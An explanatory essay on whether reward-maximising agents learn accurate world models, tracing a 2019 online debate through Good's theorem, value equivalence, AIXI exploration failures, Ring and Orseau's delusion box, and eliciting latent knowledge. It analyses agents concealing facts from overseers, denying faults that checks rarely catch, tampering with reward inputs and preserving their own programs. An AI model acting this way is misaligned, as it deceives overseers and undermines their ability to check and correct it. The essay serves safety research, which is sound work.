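# Whether reward-maximising agents learn accurate world models, and when they hide or distort them

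## The claim of 2019, the objection to it, and the terms

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, usually called an agent, acts in an environment, and the environment or the training process gives it a number, the reward, for its behaviour. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does, so that behaviour which brought high reward becomes more likely. In most current systems the policy is a large neural network. A chess program's reward can come directly from the result of the game. Many tasks have no such clear result to score, so developers often have people or another program judge the agent's behaviour and turn the judgements into reward. The person or system whose judgement sets the reward is called the overseer.

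A reward-maximising agent seems to have good reason to understand its surroundings. A chess program, for example, wins more games if it foresees its opponent's replies. A world model is the information inside an agent from which one can predict the results of actions. An instrumental incentive is a reason to have or do something because it helps to obtain something else. The common view is that reward gives an agent an instrumental incentive to build an accurate world model. But if reward depends on what an overseer thinks of the agent, the agent may gain by hiding some of what it has learned, or by not learning some things at all.

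### Turner's claim

The claim and the objection to it appeared together in October 2019, in the comments under Alex Turner's review of *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell. Turner, whom Filan (2021) later introduced on his podcast as a graduate student at Oregon State University, had spent two summers at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Rohin Shah (2019) summarised the argument of Russell's book. Nearly all AI research assumes that the machine has a definite, known objective to optimise. If people put in the wrong objective, a capable machine will pursue it anyway, and it will resist being switched off because almost any goal requires staying in operation. Russell proposed a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which starts out uncertain what those are and learns about them from human behaviour. In the formal version, the assistance game, a human and a robot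 share one reward function that only the human knows, and the robot has to infer it from what the human does. A robot that is unsure of the reward has some reason to let the human shut it down.

In *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019), Turner worried that this plan needs too many components to go right, including the robot's ability to locate the human whose preferences it should serve. He thought the machine's representation of the world should keep improving without anyone's help, because accurate predictions help to maximise reward. He therefore dismissed the fear, which he wrote a novice might have, that the machine will represent the world badly.

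Finding the human is a different problem, because the designers have to point to "this person" inside a model that does not exist yet and may not divide the world the way people do. Even if they fix part of the model's structure in advance to make this possible, the machine may have an instrumental incentive to change that structure to improve its predictions. If they point to slightly the wrong thing, the machine will infer the preferences of something other than the person. Turner made the claim about world models in passing, without proof, while separating the problems he thought optimisation would solve from those he thought it would not.

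### The reply, and the reply to the reply

A commenter on Turner's post objected to the aside, writing that the machine has an incentive to get its model right "only in directions that increase approval". The commenter argued that if the machine discovers something the human operator would disapprove of its learning, it gains by obscuring the fact or acting as if it did not know. The examples were discovering an easy way to kill all humans and discovering that God is not real.

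Turner agreed, but did not think this affected his point, because the agent's underlying model would still be accurate even if the agent did not reveal it. He had never claimed that the agent would tell people every truth it learned.

The commenter answered that this depends on whether the machine expects its overseers to prefer an agent that has an accurate model and deceives them, or one whose model is less accurate in a way they like. A preference for less accuracy is plausible, since in some work on algorithmic bias a system is forbidden to draw certain conclusions whether or not they are accurate. More generally, the commenter argued, anyone who wants a system rewarded for approval to have a given property, including accuracy, has to check that the property raises approval in all cases and for all users. Where it does not, the system has an incentive to lack it.

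The objection was at first about concealment, where the agent has the information but does not report it or show it in behaviour that the overseer sees. It later became stronger and covered distortion, where the agent's own world model is less accurate than it could be because the inaccuracy earns more reward. Turner's reply addresses only concealment.

A small sum shows when each side would be right. Take some fact the overseer does not want the agent to know. Let *a* be the extra reward the agent can earn by using the fact in ways the overseer does not mind. Let *d* be the reward it loses if it is open about knowing, and *c* the expected cost of hiding, which includes the chance of discovery. Leave aside the effort of learning the fact. Then:

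- an agent that knows and is open about it gains *a* − *d*;
- an agent that knows and hides it gains *a* − *c*;
- an agent that never learned it gains 0.

Turner's reply holds when *c* is smaller than both *a* and *d*, because an agent then gets the most reward by having an accurate model and hiding what it knows. The commenter's last point holds when *c* and *d* are both larger than *a*, because the agent then gets the most reward by not knowing. The two examples differ in the size of *a*. The chemistry behind an easy way to kill people is also useful for medicine and industry, so *a* is large and an agent would give up a lot of reward by not knowing it. Whether God exists makes little difference to most tasks, so *a* is close to zero, and even a slight risk in hiding the answer would make it better for the agent not to have one.

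Turner ended by saying that the commenter had misread the passage as being about approval-directed agents. His claim was that "normal maximizers will learn to build good models as part of capability generalization", the process by which skill learned in some situations carries over to others. The commenter apologised for missing the line where the post switched from one design to the other, which ended this part of the discussion. Whether the objection still stands depends on how the two kinds of agent differ.

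### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed the design that Turner was contrasting with Russell's. *Approval directed agents*, hosted on the website Arbital, describes an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. He then takes the action with the highest expected rating, without waiting for Hugh to rate them.

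The drawback is that Arthur only does what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two sets the limit. In chess he plays the moves that Hugh would think good, which may not be the best moves. In return, Christiano hoped, the design would fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur does listless work, and somebody soon notices. By contrast, a machine with a badly specified goal works against its users and has a motive to conceal the problem. The one exception Christiano allowed is that Hugh might approve of actions that conceal the mistake. The commenter's objection starts from a similar concern.

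The objection applies more strongly to another part of the proposal. Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and he might do so through internal goal-directed thinking, running whatever calculations improve the prediction. Christiano suggested that these internal decisions could follow approval too, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly. He argued that such an agent would not look for errors in Hugh's ratings to exploit. But this also makes Arthur's learning depend on Hugh's approval. If Hugh would prefer that Arthur not look into a subject, Arthur does not, so the design can leave a gap in his world model even when it works as intended.

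An approval-directed agent is easily confused with one that tries to maximise its overseer's approval. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, distinguished the two, following an earlier discussion by Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the output of a human evaluation will manipulate or deceive the human to raise it. An approval-directed agent submits its plans to the human as he is now, and because he has not been brainwashed, he rates a plan to brainwash him poorly.

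Byrnes listed two difficulties and did not claim to have solved either. There are far too many plans for a real person to rate, so a learned imitation of the person has to rate them, and it may rate them differently than the person would. The imitation also knows only what the person knows, so it cannot judge a plan that depends on a physical concept no human has heard of, however accurate the agent's own model is.

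Other commenters on Turner's post doubted that approval-direction was any safer than Russell's plan. One pointed out that such an agent also has to learn what "considered at length" means, and needs a model of the current user to start from. Turner answered that the agent only has to imitate the user's ratings, which does not require finding a person inside its world model, and that poor imitation should reduce performance, whereas Russell's plan might lead to disaster. He may be right about how much harm an error would do, but he gives no reason to expect the agent's beliefs to be accurate.

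### Two senses of "reward maximiser"

"Normal maximizers" is also ambiguous, and people use "reward maximiser" for two different things. One is an agent that plans to obtain reward. It has some representation of reward, predicts the results of its actions, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The other is a policy that training selected because it obtained reward, and which may contain no representation of reward. Christiano made a similar point about searching for agents by testing their behaviour. He wrote that agents that maximised reported approval in the tests need not do so elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximise their reproductive fitness even though evolution selected them for it.

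Turner's description of what the machine "is incentivized" to do fits the planner best, though he later rejected this way of speaking about reward. A planner has its own reason to learn whatever it expects to help, including things that never came up in training. A selected policy is instead shaped by training, which favours networks whose internal predictions raised reward in the situations it covered. Training does not favour accuracy on matters that made no difference to reward in those situations. Concluding that the policy has a generally good world model therefore requires the further assumption that skill carries over to other situations, which Turner calls "capability generalization" in his closing remark.

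The objection divides in the same way. A planner that models its overseer can hide a fact on purpose, but it will find it harder to avoid learning a particular fact, because it would have to guess beforehand which area contains the unwelcome fact and avoid all of it. A selected policy can conceal things without any plan. If overseers gave lower ratings to answers that contained unwelcome facts, training will have strengthened the habit of omitting them, and it could in principle have weakened whatever inside the network produced them.

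The planner and the selected policy can be hard to tell apart from outside. Another commenter under Turner's post made this point about systems trained end to end to write plans. One system might optimise for a goal and then print its plan, while a much more dangerous one might optimise the probability that its operators *think* they are looking at a plan for that goal. Both would look successful as long as the operators were satisfied.

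This bears on the misreading that ended the exchange. Turner was right that Christiano's agent is a special design, since it follows a predictor of ratings and nobody selects it for maximising a signal. But the objection applies whenever an overseer's judgement sets the reward, which can be true of an ordinary reward maximiser, in either sense. It therefore applies to an assistant whose reward comes from human ratings, whether or not anybody calls the assistant approval-directed. It does not apply to a chess program rewarded for winning, because the rules of chess do not depend on what the program knows.

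### What the agent learns, what it reports and what it acts on

Turner and the commenter were partly answering different questions. An agent has learned a fact if its world model contains the fact. It reports the fact if it passes it on, for instance when somebody asks. It acts on the fact if the fact changes its choices. Turner's claim concerned only learning. The commenter's phrase about obscuring a fact concerned reporting, and the phrase about acting as if the agent did not know it concerned action. Only the commenter's remark about overseers who might prefer a less accurate model concerned learning.

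The answers can differ, since an agent can know a fact, deny it and still use it. It can also know a fact, state it freely and act as though it hardly mattered, as an example of Christiano's shows. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Hugh gives a rating of 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to any other. Crossing therefore has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. His estimate of the danger may be accurate, and he would give it to anyone who asked, but the ratings take no account of how bad a collapse would be. Christiano's remedy was for Hugh to give a very bad rating for wrongly crossing and a small penalty for too much caution, which requires no change to Arthur's world model.

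The three questions also call for different evidence. Researchers can find out what an agent reports by asking it. They have to find out what it acts on by watching its choices in situations where the fact would make a difference, preferably including some where the agent does not expect to be watched. What it has learned is harder to establish, because an agent that neither mentions a fact nor acts on it may be unaware of the fact or may be concealing it. Researchers then need either a proof that the agent could not perform so well without the information, or a way to look inside the network.

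## When the truth is worth learning to a reward maximiser: results from 1967 to 2020

Turner did not prove that accurate predictions help an agent get reward, but decision theorists had proved something close to this decades earlier for agents that plan. Their proof rests on a few assumptions. Several later results about reinforcement learning describe what happens when one of those assumptions fails, or when the fact to be learned makes no difference to reward.

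### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Suppose somebody wants to bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given many further facts. On the theory Ayer was criticising, each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so the theory gave no reason to base the bet on the better-informed one.

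The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", but he was not the first. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had proved a similar result in a note published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and L. J. Savage gave an independent proof in 1954.

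Good's agent has to choose one of several acts. It does not know which of the hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on is true, but it has a probability for each. Write uᵢⱼ for what act j yields if Hᵢ is true; for a reward maximiser, this is reward. Before choosing, the agent can make an observation at no cost, with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. The expected reward is then:

- if it chooses at once, maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ;
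- if it looks first, Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

Good proved that looking at the evidence before acting is never worth less than acting without looking. The uninformed agent has to choose a single act for all the results it might have seen. The informed agent can choose the best act for each result, even if that is the same act every time, so it can always do at least as well. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes the uninformed agent's expected utility as the maximum of a weighted average, and the informed agent's as the corresponding average of the maxima. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to raise total income. If it can choose a separate tax regime for each state, total income will be at least as high as under the best single regime for the whole country.

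The value of the information is the difference between the two figures. It is zero if one act is best whatever the observation, and positive otherwise.

A firm must decide whether to ship a product that is faulty with probability 0.3. Shipping pays 10 if the product is sound and −20 if it is faulty, and holding it back pays 0. Without knowing which it is, the firm expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 from shipping, so it ships. If it can first find out whether the product is faulty, it ships only if the product is sound. Its expected payoff is then 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the information is worth 7 − 1 = 6.

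Less reliable information is worth less. Suppose a test passes 90% of sound products but also 20% of faulty ones. If the firm ships only the products that pass, it expects 0.63 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 5.1, so the test is worth 4.1. Some true information is worth nothing. Shipping has a positive expected reward as long as the probability of a fault is below one third, so a report that moves this probability from 0.30 to 0.32 makes the firm's beliefs more accurate but does not change its decision or improve its expected reward.

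These results hold in expectation, calculated using the agent's own probabilities. A single observation can still mislead the agent, and an agent with badly wrong probabilities may misjudge what an observation is worth.

### What the theorem assumes

The information must be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that getting it uses up no money, time or opportunities. The agent must maximise expected reward and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) relaxes the updating condition somewhat by extending the result to agents whose evidence is itself uncertain.

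Good's theorem leaves less room for error about what evidence the agent has received. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions, and a viewer who can only tell the direction to within one step. If the hand points at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so a viewer who updates mechanically comes to favour "even" whenever the answer is odd, and "odd" whenever it is even. Offered bets on odd and even that each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, the viewer would buy the losing one every time, and would do better not to look. The example only works if the viewer cannot tell which evidence the glance has provided. Ahmed and Salow grant that this is controversial, but think the controversy is enough to show that Good's theorem is not a platitude.

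The assumption that matters most for the objection to Turner is that learning changes nothing else that reward depends on. Schwarz gives two cases where it does. In one, you can read a plot summary before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The summary would spoil the novel, so you prefer to choose without it. In the other, you choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, and $2 in the white box if she expected you not to. You think the two equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box and expect $1. If you do, you become confident that she foresaw it and take the black box, which was worth 50 cents by your original odds. The weather doesn't affect the money, but you lose by checking it because the predictor filled the boxes according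 to whether she expected you to check. Some Bayesians would say that all such exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning, a view that Wheeler describes as part of Bayesian lore. On that reading the theorem still holds, but one has to ask in every case whether the information is free.

An overseer's disapproval can also lower the reward for learning the truth. In the shipping example, if a manager deducts more than 6 whenever the firm's agent has inspected the product, the agent does better not to inspect. Good's proof requires that the agent can look and then act as if it had not. If the manager judges only what the agent says and does, the agent can still do this, so learning the truth cannot lower its expected reward and Turner's reply is correct. The proof fails if hiding the knowledge lowers the agent's reward.

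### A test on a diagram

Good's formula requires all the probabilities and rewards. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that requires only a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what. The diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. One kind of node represents the agent's decision, another represents its utility (here, reward), and the rest represent other features of the situation. An arrow from a feature into the decision means that the agent observes that feature before it decides. Other arrows represent causal influence.

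A feature X has value of information if observing X raises the best expected reward the agent can get. The test for this adds an arrow from X to the decision, then checks whether any path from X to the reward nodes that the decision affects is open, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Paths can follow arrows in either direction. A node the agent observes closes a path if it passes influence along the path or is a common cause of its two neighbours on the path. A common effect of its two neighbours closes the path unless the agent observes that effect or something downstream of it. If every path is closed, X has no value of information, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. If any path is open, X has value for some choice of probabilities and rewards.

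Statisticians already knew that observing X has no value if every path between X and reward is closed. Everitt and colleagues gave what they describe as the first correct proof that no test using only the diagram could rule out value in more cases than this. An open path shows only that X and reward may be statistically related, and reward can depend on a fact without the best choice depending on it. So for any diagram with an open path, they had to show how to build a case in which observing X raises the best attainable reward.

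Their main example is a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. The program sees each applicant's gender and high school. In this imaginary population, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. The school therefore has value of information, but gender doesn't. Race doesn't either, because it affects grades only through the school, which the program already sees. If the program couldn't see the school, knowing an applicant's race would become useful. So whether a fact is worth learning depends on what else the agent knows. An agent's actions can also vary with a fact it has no reason to learn. While the program can see the school, its best predictions differ by race, even though learning an applicant's race wouldn't improve them.

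The definition compares the best available policies, so it applies both to reward maximisers that plan and to policies that training selected, provided that training comes close to the best policy. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The definition covers one decision at a time, and using it requires knowing the causal structure. It cannot rank incentives, and an open path does not prove that a fact has value in any particular case.

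It also assumes, as Good did, that the world doesn't react to the agent's access to information. The analyst adds an arrow from X to the decision to let the agent see X, and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. If an overseer would respond to the agent's access, the analyst has to add that response to the diagram separately.

### Facts that make no difference to reward

Just as the prediction program doesn't need information about gender, an agent that plans many steps ahead may not need information about most of its surroundings. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out how inaccurate such an agent's world model can be without reducing the reward it gets.

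In their setting a model has two parts, the reward for each action in each state and the probabilities of the states that may follow. A planner uses the model to work out how good each state is. It starts with a function *v* that gives every state a score. For a state *s* and a policy π, it lets the policy choose an action, takes the reward that the model predicts, and adds the score of the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The average of this sum is the Bellman update of *v* at *s*:

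T_π *v*(*s*) = E[ *r*(*s*, A) + γ *v*(S′) ],

where A is the action and S′ the next state. If the planner repeats the update, the scores converge on the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from each state, the policy's value function.

Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model, even if one is accurate and the other is false in many ways.

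For example, suppose an action leads to state A with probability 0.5, to B with probability 0.3 and to C with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the planner uses only a function that scores A and B at 10 and C at 0, which has a true average of 8. Any model that gives C a probability of 0.2 has the same average, including one in which A never happens and B happens 80% of the time. Now suppose the planner also needs a function that scores A at 10 and B and C at 0, which has a true average of 5. A model matches this average only if it gives A a probability of 0.5. Matching both averages therefore leaves 0.3 for B, so all three probabilities must be correct.

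In general, each pairing of a policy with a function imposes one equation per state on the transition probabilities. Adding policies or functions adds equations, which can shrink the set of admissible models but never enlarge it. For an environment with |S| states, |A| actions and a known reward, Grimm and colleagues showed that *m* policies and *k* functions, none of them redundant, leave a set of admissible models with dimension at most |S|(|S||A| − *mk*). When there are as many policies as actions and as many functions as states, the bound is zero and only the true model remains. A function that is a weighted sum of functions already included rules out no further models, so a thousand tasks that all depend on the same few features of the world may require no more accuracy than a handful.

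The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 and which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without access to their rules. One part of its network converts observations into a list of numbers called an internal state. A second part takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and the reward. A third part takes an internal state and outputs a value, which is the total reward to expect from there, and a policy, which indicates which actions look promising. MuZero uses these parts to search through simulated sequences of actions, then chooses its real action based on the results.

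MuZero's training compares predicted rewards with actual rewards, predicted values with estimates based on how the game continued, and predicted policies with the actions the search preferred. It doesn't require the internal state to hold enough information to reconstruct the board. Grimm and colleagues conjectured that this amounts to an approximate form of value equivalence, though they acknowledged leaving out many details. Among the five methods they compared, only MuZero's model had to work for both many policies and many functions, and they thought this might explain why it performed best. Later researchers measured how accurate its learned model became.

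An agent's errors about irrelevant things can be harmless, and Grimm and colleagues found that avoiding them can reduce its reward. They gave agents models of limited capacity and trained some to predict the next state as well as possible and others to be value equivalent. On three small tasks (moving between four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart), agents with value-equivalent models collected more reward, especially when capacity was most limited. The researchers also proved that the model which best fits the observed transitions can fail to be value equivalent even when a value-equivalent model of the same size exists. A small network that uses capacity to model the clouds in the background has less left to model the ball. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, also criticises classical approaches to model learning for ignoring what the model is for.

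This considerably narrows Turner's claim for policies that training selects, because the range of training tasks determines how much of the world they must represent accurately. Errors about the rest are harmless on those tasks, and the agent is not hiding anything. But an overseer who later asks the agent about something its tasks never involved may get a wrong answer that the agent had no reason to correct.

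### Truths that cost too much to find out

A reinforcement learning agent may not learn even relevant facts, because it usually has to give up reward to get information. To find out what an action does, it has to take that action and forgo whatever reward a more familiar one would have brought.

The simplest version of the problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild used a two-armed bandit to model a shop that does not know how its customers will respond to two possible prices. He showed that a shop that discounts the future and experiments optimally may still settle permanently on the less profitable price. After enough poor results with the better price, further trials are no longer worth their expected cost, so the shop never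 gets the evidence that would correct its mistake.

An example with certain payoffs makes the arithmetic easy. A known option pays 0.5 a round. An untried option pays either 0.9 in every round, with probability 0.2, or 0.1 in every round, with probability 0.8. On average the first trial of it pays 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, which is 0.24 less than the known option. One trial settles the question. With probability 0.2 the agent then gains 0.4 in every later round, and otherwise it goes back to the known option, so the expected gain is 0.08 a round. With discount factor γ, the trial is worth

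−0.24 + 0.08 × γ / (1 − γ),

which is positive only if γ is above 0.75. At γ = 0.9 the agent gains 0.48 by trying. At γ = 0.5 it would lose 0.16, so it never tries, and it never learns which kind of option it has passed over. If somebody offered to tell this impatient agent the answer for nothing, it would accept, because the answer would then be worth 0.08 a round from the first round on. Good's theorem still applies to it, but in its situation nobody offers free answers.

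The agent in this example believes that the untried option is good with probability 0.2. This belief is not distorted and may be a reasonable estimate, but it never improves. Agents with worse starting beliefs can get stuck in worse positions, and the results on AIXI show how bad this can be.

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs. It rules out environments that conflict with what it has seen, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run it, since the calculation never ends. Because AIXI has unlimited computing power and excludes no computable hypothesis, one might expect it to eventually learn the truth and act on it. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers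 conjectured that in any computable environment AIXI would come to act as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

The conjecture is false. Hutter had already noted in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no agent of this universal kind can match the fully informed agent in every environment. Laurent Orseau then showed, in papers of 2010 and 2013, that AIXI falls short of optimal behaviour in some computable environments however long it runs. Roughly, his proof starts with an environment in which one action is always safe and another always brings a loss. Once AIXI assigns this environment a high enough probability, it stops trying the bad action. But the real environment may behave this way only until AIXI last tries that action, and then change so that the action becomes the best one available. AIXI never learns of the change, because it would have to try the action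 again to detect it. Its predictions about the path it follows can be excellent throughout, even though it doesn't know what would happen if it acted differently.

Orseau's argument uses AIXI's usual preference for short programs. Jan Leike and Hutter examined the starting weights in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Which programs count as short depends on the programming language, and AIXI's designer can choose any universal one. They found that a bad choice can cause drastic failures and that AIXI may keep the bias indefinitely because it explores too little to remove it. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a "dogmatic prior", which can be built to make AIXI stick to any computable policy as long as the reward it expects from that policy doesn't fall too close to zero. The prior gives a high initial probability to environments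 in which any departure from the policy leads to a state with no reward ever after, so the agent has a strong reason never to test that belief.

These results count against the unqualified form of Turner's claim because they concern an agent that reasons perfectly from its starting beliefs and wants only reward. Designers usually address the problem by making the agent explore more than it would by its own calculation. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that adding such exploration can repair AIXI's failure to converge on optimal behaviour. In the example with two options, a Thompson sampler would draw the optimistic hypothesis in about one round in five, so it would soon try the unknown option, whatever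 its discount factor. An impatient agent would then be giving up expected reward, by its own estimate, in order to learn, and its extra accuracy would be the result of the designers' decision to add exploration.

### When the agent controls what it sees

All the results so far assume that reward comes from the world and that the agent can raise it only by acting on the world. An agent with enough control over its surroundings may have a more direct way to raise its reward. Ring and Orseau modelled this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device called the delusion box. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument that AIXI would find ways to seize its reward channel.

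Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and at every step the agent can give the box a program that changes the observation before it arrives. At the start the box changes nothing. Ring and Orseau considered four agents built like AIXI that differ in what they try to maximise, and assumed that each had explored enough to be fairly sure that the box exists. They gave arguments for their conclusions, but claimed full proofs only for some.

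The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It will do this once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − *r*) to the box's existence, if not sooner, where *r* is the average reward it could get without the box. An agent that would otherwise average 0.5 will therefore do it by the time it is about two-thirds sure that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent gets its utility when its observations show that it has reached some goal. It programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that would count as success, if that is quicker than actually reaching the goal.

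The prediction-seeking agent gets its utility by predicting its next observation correctly. This rewards accuracy directly, but the agent can also raise its score by using the box to make its observations easier to predict. Ring and Orseau argued that it would find this solution early. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, by weight, so the number of mistakes needed to settle on a hypothesis grows with the logarithm of how improbable it was at the start. The exact truth about a complicated world may have had a starting probability of one in a million, and would take about twenty mistakes to find. The hypothesis that there is a box of this kind somewhere is far less specific, and might take three or four. The agent therefore learns about the box long before it understands the world behind it. It then programs the box to send a constant signal, predicts the signal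 perfectly and makes no further progress on anything else.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it looks for observations it cannot predict. Signals it has written for itself rule out nothing, so it has to get its observations from the real world. Ring and Orseau concluded that this type of agent might be the most suitable for general intelligence. But because its goal is knowledge, it would have no particular reason to do anything useful with what it learned.

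The damage to the world model differs among the three agents that use the box. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they stop receiving information about the real environment. The reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward and can leave the rest of its input unchanged, so its world model may still be accurate. Ring and Orseau compared its behaviour to drug use, but noted that the agent can still reason and receive information.

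*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treated the delusion box as one of two kinds of reward tampering. An agent can alter the function that computes its reward, or it can alter the information that this function receives about the world, as the box does. Bill Hibbard had proposed a remedy for the second kind, which *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends. In his design, the agent's utility depends on the state of the world according to its model, rather than directly on its observations. The model predicts that using the box will improve the observations but not the world, so the agent has no reason to use it. Hibbard accepted that this design needs an accurate model to work, but replied that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. He gave the example that he might shoot himself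 while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

Ring and Orseau then asked what the agents would do if they could be destroyed. In this version, the agent's program is part of the world, which can read and rewrite it. They examined a special case in which the only program that can replace the reinforcement-learning agent's is a "simpleton" that always sets the box to deliver zero. The agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step until the simpleton replaces it. Maximising reward is then the same as preserving its program, so the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

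An agent in that position still needs to know whatever bears on the safety of its program and its box, which would include who can change them, what might lead those people to do it, and how to stop them. Ring and Orseau pointed out that an agent which understands its environment better can plan better to avoid danger, so it has some reason to explore when it can do so safely. The prediction-seeking agent faces a harsher choice, because looking out for threats means letting in observations that it might fail to predict. But exploring can be dangerous, and here Orseau's argument about AIXI applies again. In some environments a survival agent will stop trying an action that once seemed to damage its program, and will never discover that the action has become harmless. The agent has no further reason to learn about the task its designers had in mind, except where failing at it might lead somebody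 to interfere with the box.

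## How an overseer with a partial view can reward concealment: theory from 2021 to 2024

If an agent's reward depends on what an overseer believes, a false report may be enough to get reward for something that hasn't happened, even without a delusion box. How often the overseer checks determines whether a false report increases the agent's reward, and also whether the agent benefits from knowing the truth.

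Suppose an agent reports on products and can examine each one first at no cost. It gets 0 for reporting "fault" and 1 for reporting "no fault". But if it reports "no fault" and the overseer checks and finds one, it gets −4 instead. Let *q* be the chance that the overseer checks a faulty product. Denying a real fault then has an expected reward of

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−4) = 1 − 5*q*.

Admitting the fault earns a reward of 0, so denial has the higher expected reward whenever *q* is below 0.2. When checks are that rare, the agent's best policy is to report "no fault" every time. Examining the product wouldn't change its report, so the agent has no reason to look. If it doesn't look, its reports on faulty products are all false, but it isn't hiding anything it knows.

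Now suppose that some faults are easier to see than others. A product is sound with probability 0.7. With probability 0.1 it has a visible fault, which the overseer checks for half the time, and with probability 0.2 it has a hidden fault, which the overseer checks for only 5% of the time. Denying a visible fault loses 1.5 on average, while denying a hidden one gains 0.75. The expected reward per product is then:

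- 0.7 − 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.70 for an agent that reports "no fault" every time without looking;
- 0.70 for an agent that looks and reports honestly;
- 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.85 for an agent that looks and denies only the hidden faults.

The last agent needs to know about both the products and the overseer. If it could tell that a product was faulty but not which kind of fault it had, it would expect a check with probability 0.2. Admitting and denying the fault would then give the same expected reward, and the agent would earn 0.70 again. Weak checking can therefore remove the reason to learn, but when checking is uneven, an agent is rewarded for accurate knowledge of the world and of where the overseer looks.

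That knowledge can still be incomplete. The agent that earns 0.85 gives the same report on a sound product as on one with a hidden fault, so it could earn just as much without being able to tell them apart. It only has to recognise the faults that the overseer is likely to find. It would have a reason to learn about hidden faults if it had another use for the information, such as predicting which products customers will return.

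### Eliciting latent knowledge

A well-known problem in AI alignment starts from a model that does have such a second task. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows about events that its overseers can't see.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) describes a vault that protects a diamond with trapdoors, robot arms and other devices too complicated for a person to operate. Developers train a program, the predictor, on video from the vault's camera. It predicts the rest of a video from the start and a proposed series of actions. A planning program then looks for actions whose predicted video ends with the diamond on its pedestal. Some of those actions may let a thief take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place. The predicted video looks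 fine, although the predictor may have modelled the theft to produce it.

Training rewards the predictor for accurate predictions, not for anyone's approval, so it creates no incentive to leave the theft out of the predictor's world model, at least as far as the theft affects what the camera records. Turner's claim about learning fits the predictor well. The remaining problem is extracting the information from it.

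The obvious method is to add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on cases that people understand, using people's answers as the correct ones, and hope that it also answers well in cases they don't understand. But two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator reports in human terms what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. Both give the same answer when the camera shows what is really there, but when the thief has put up the screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

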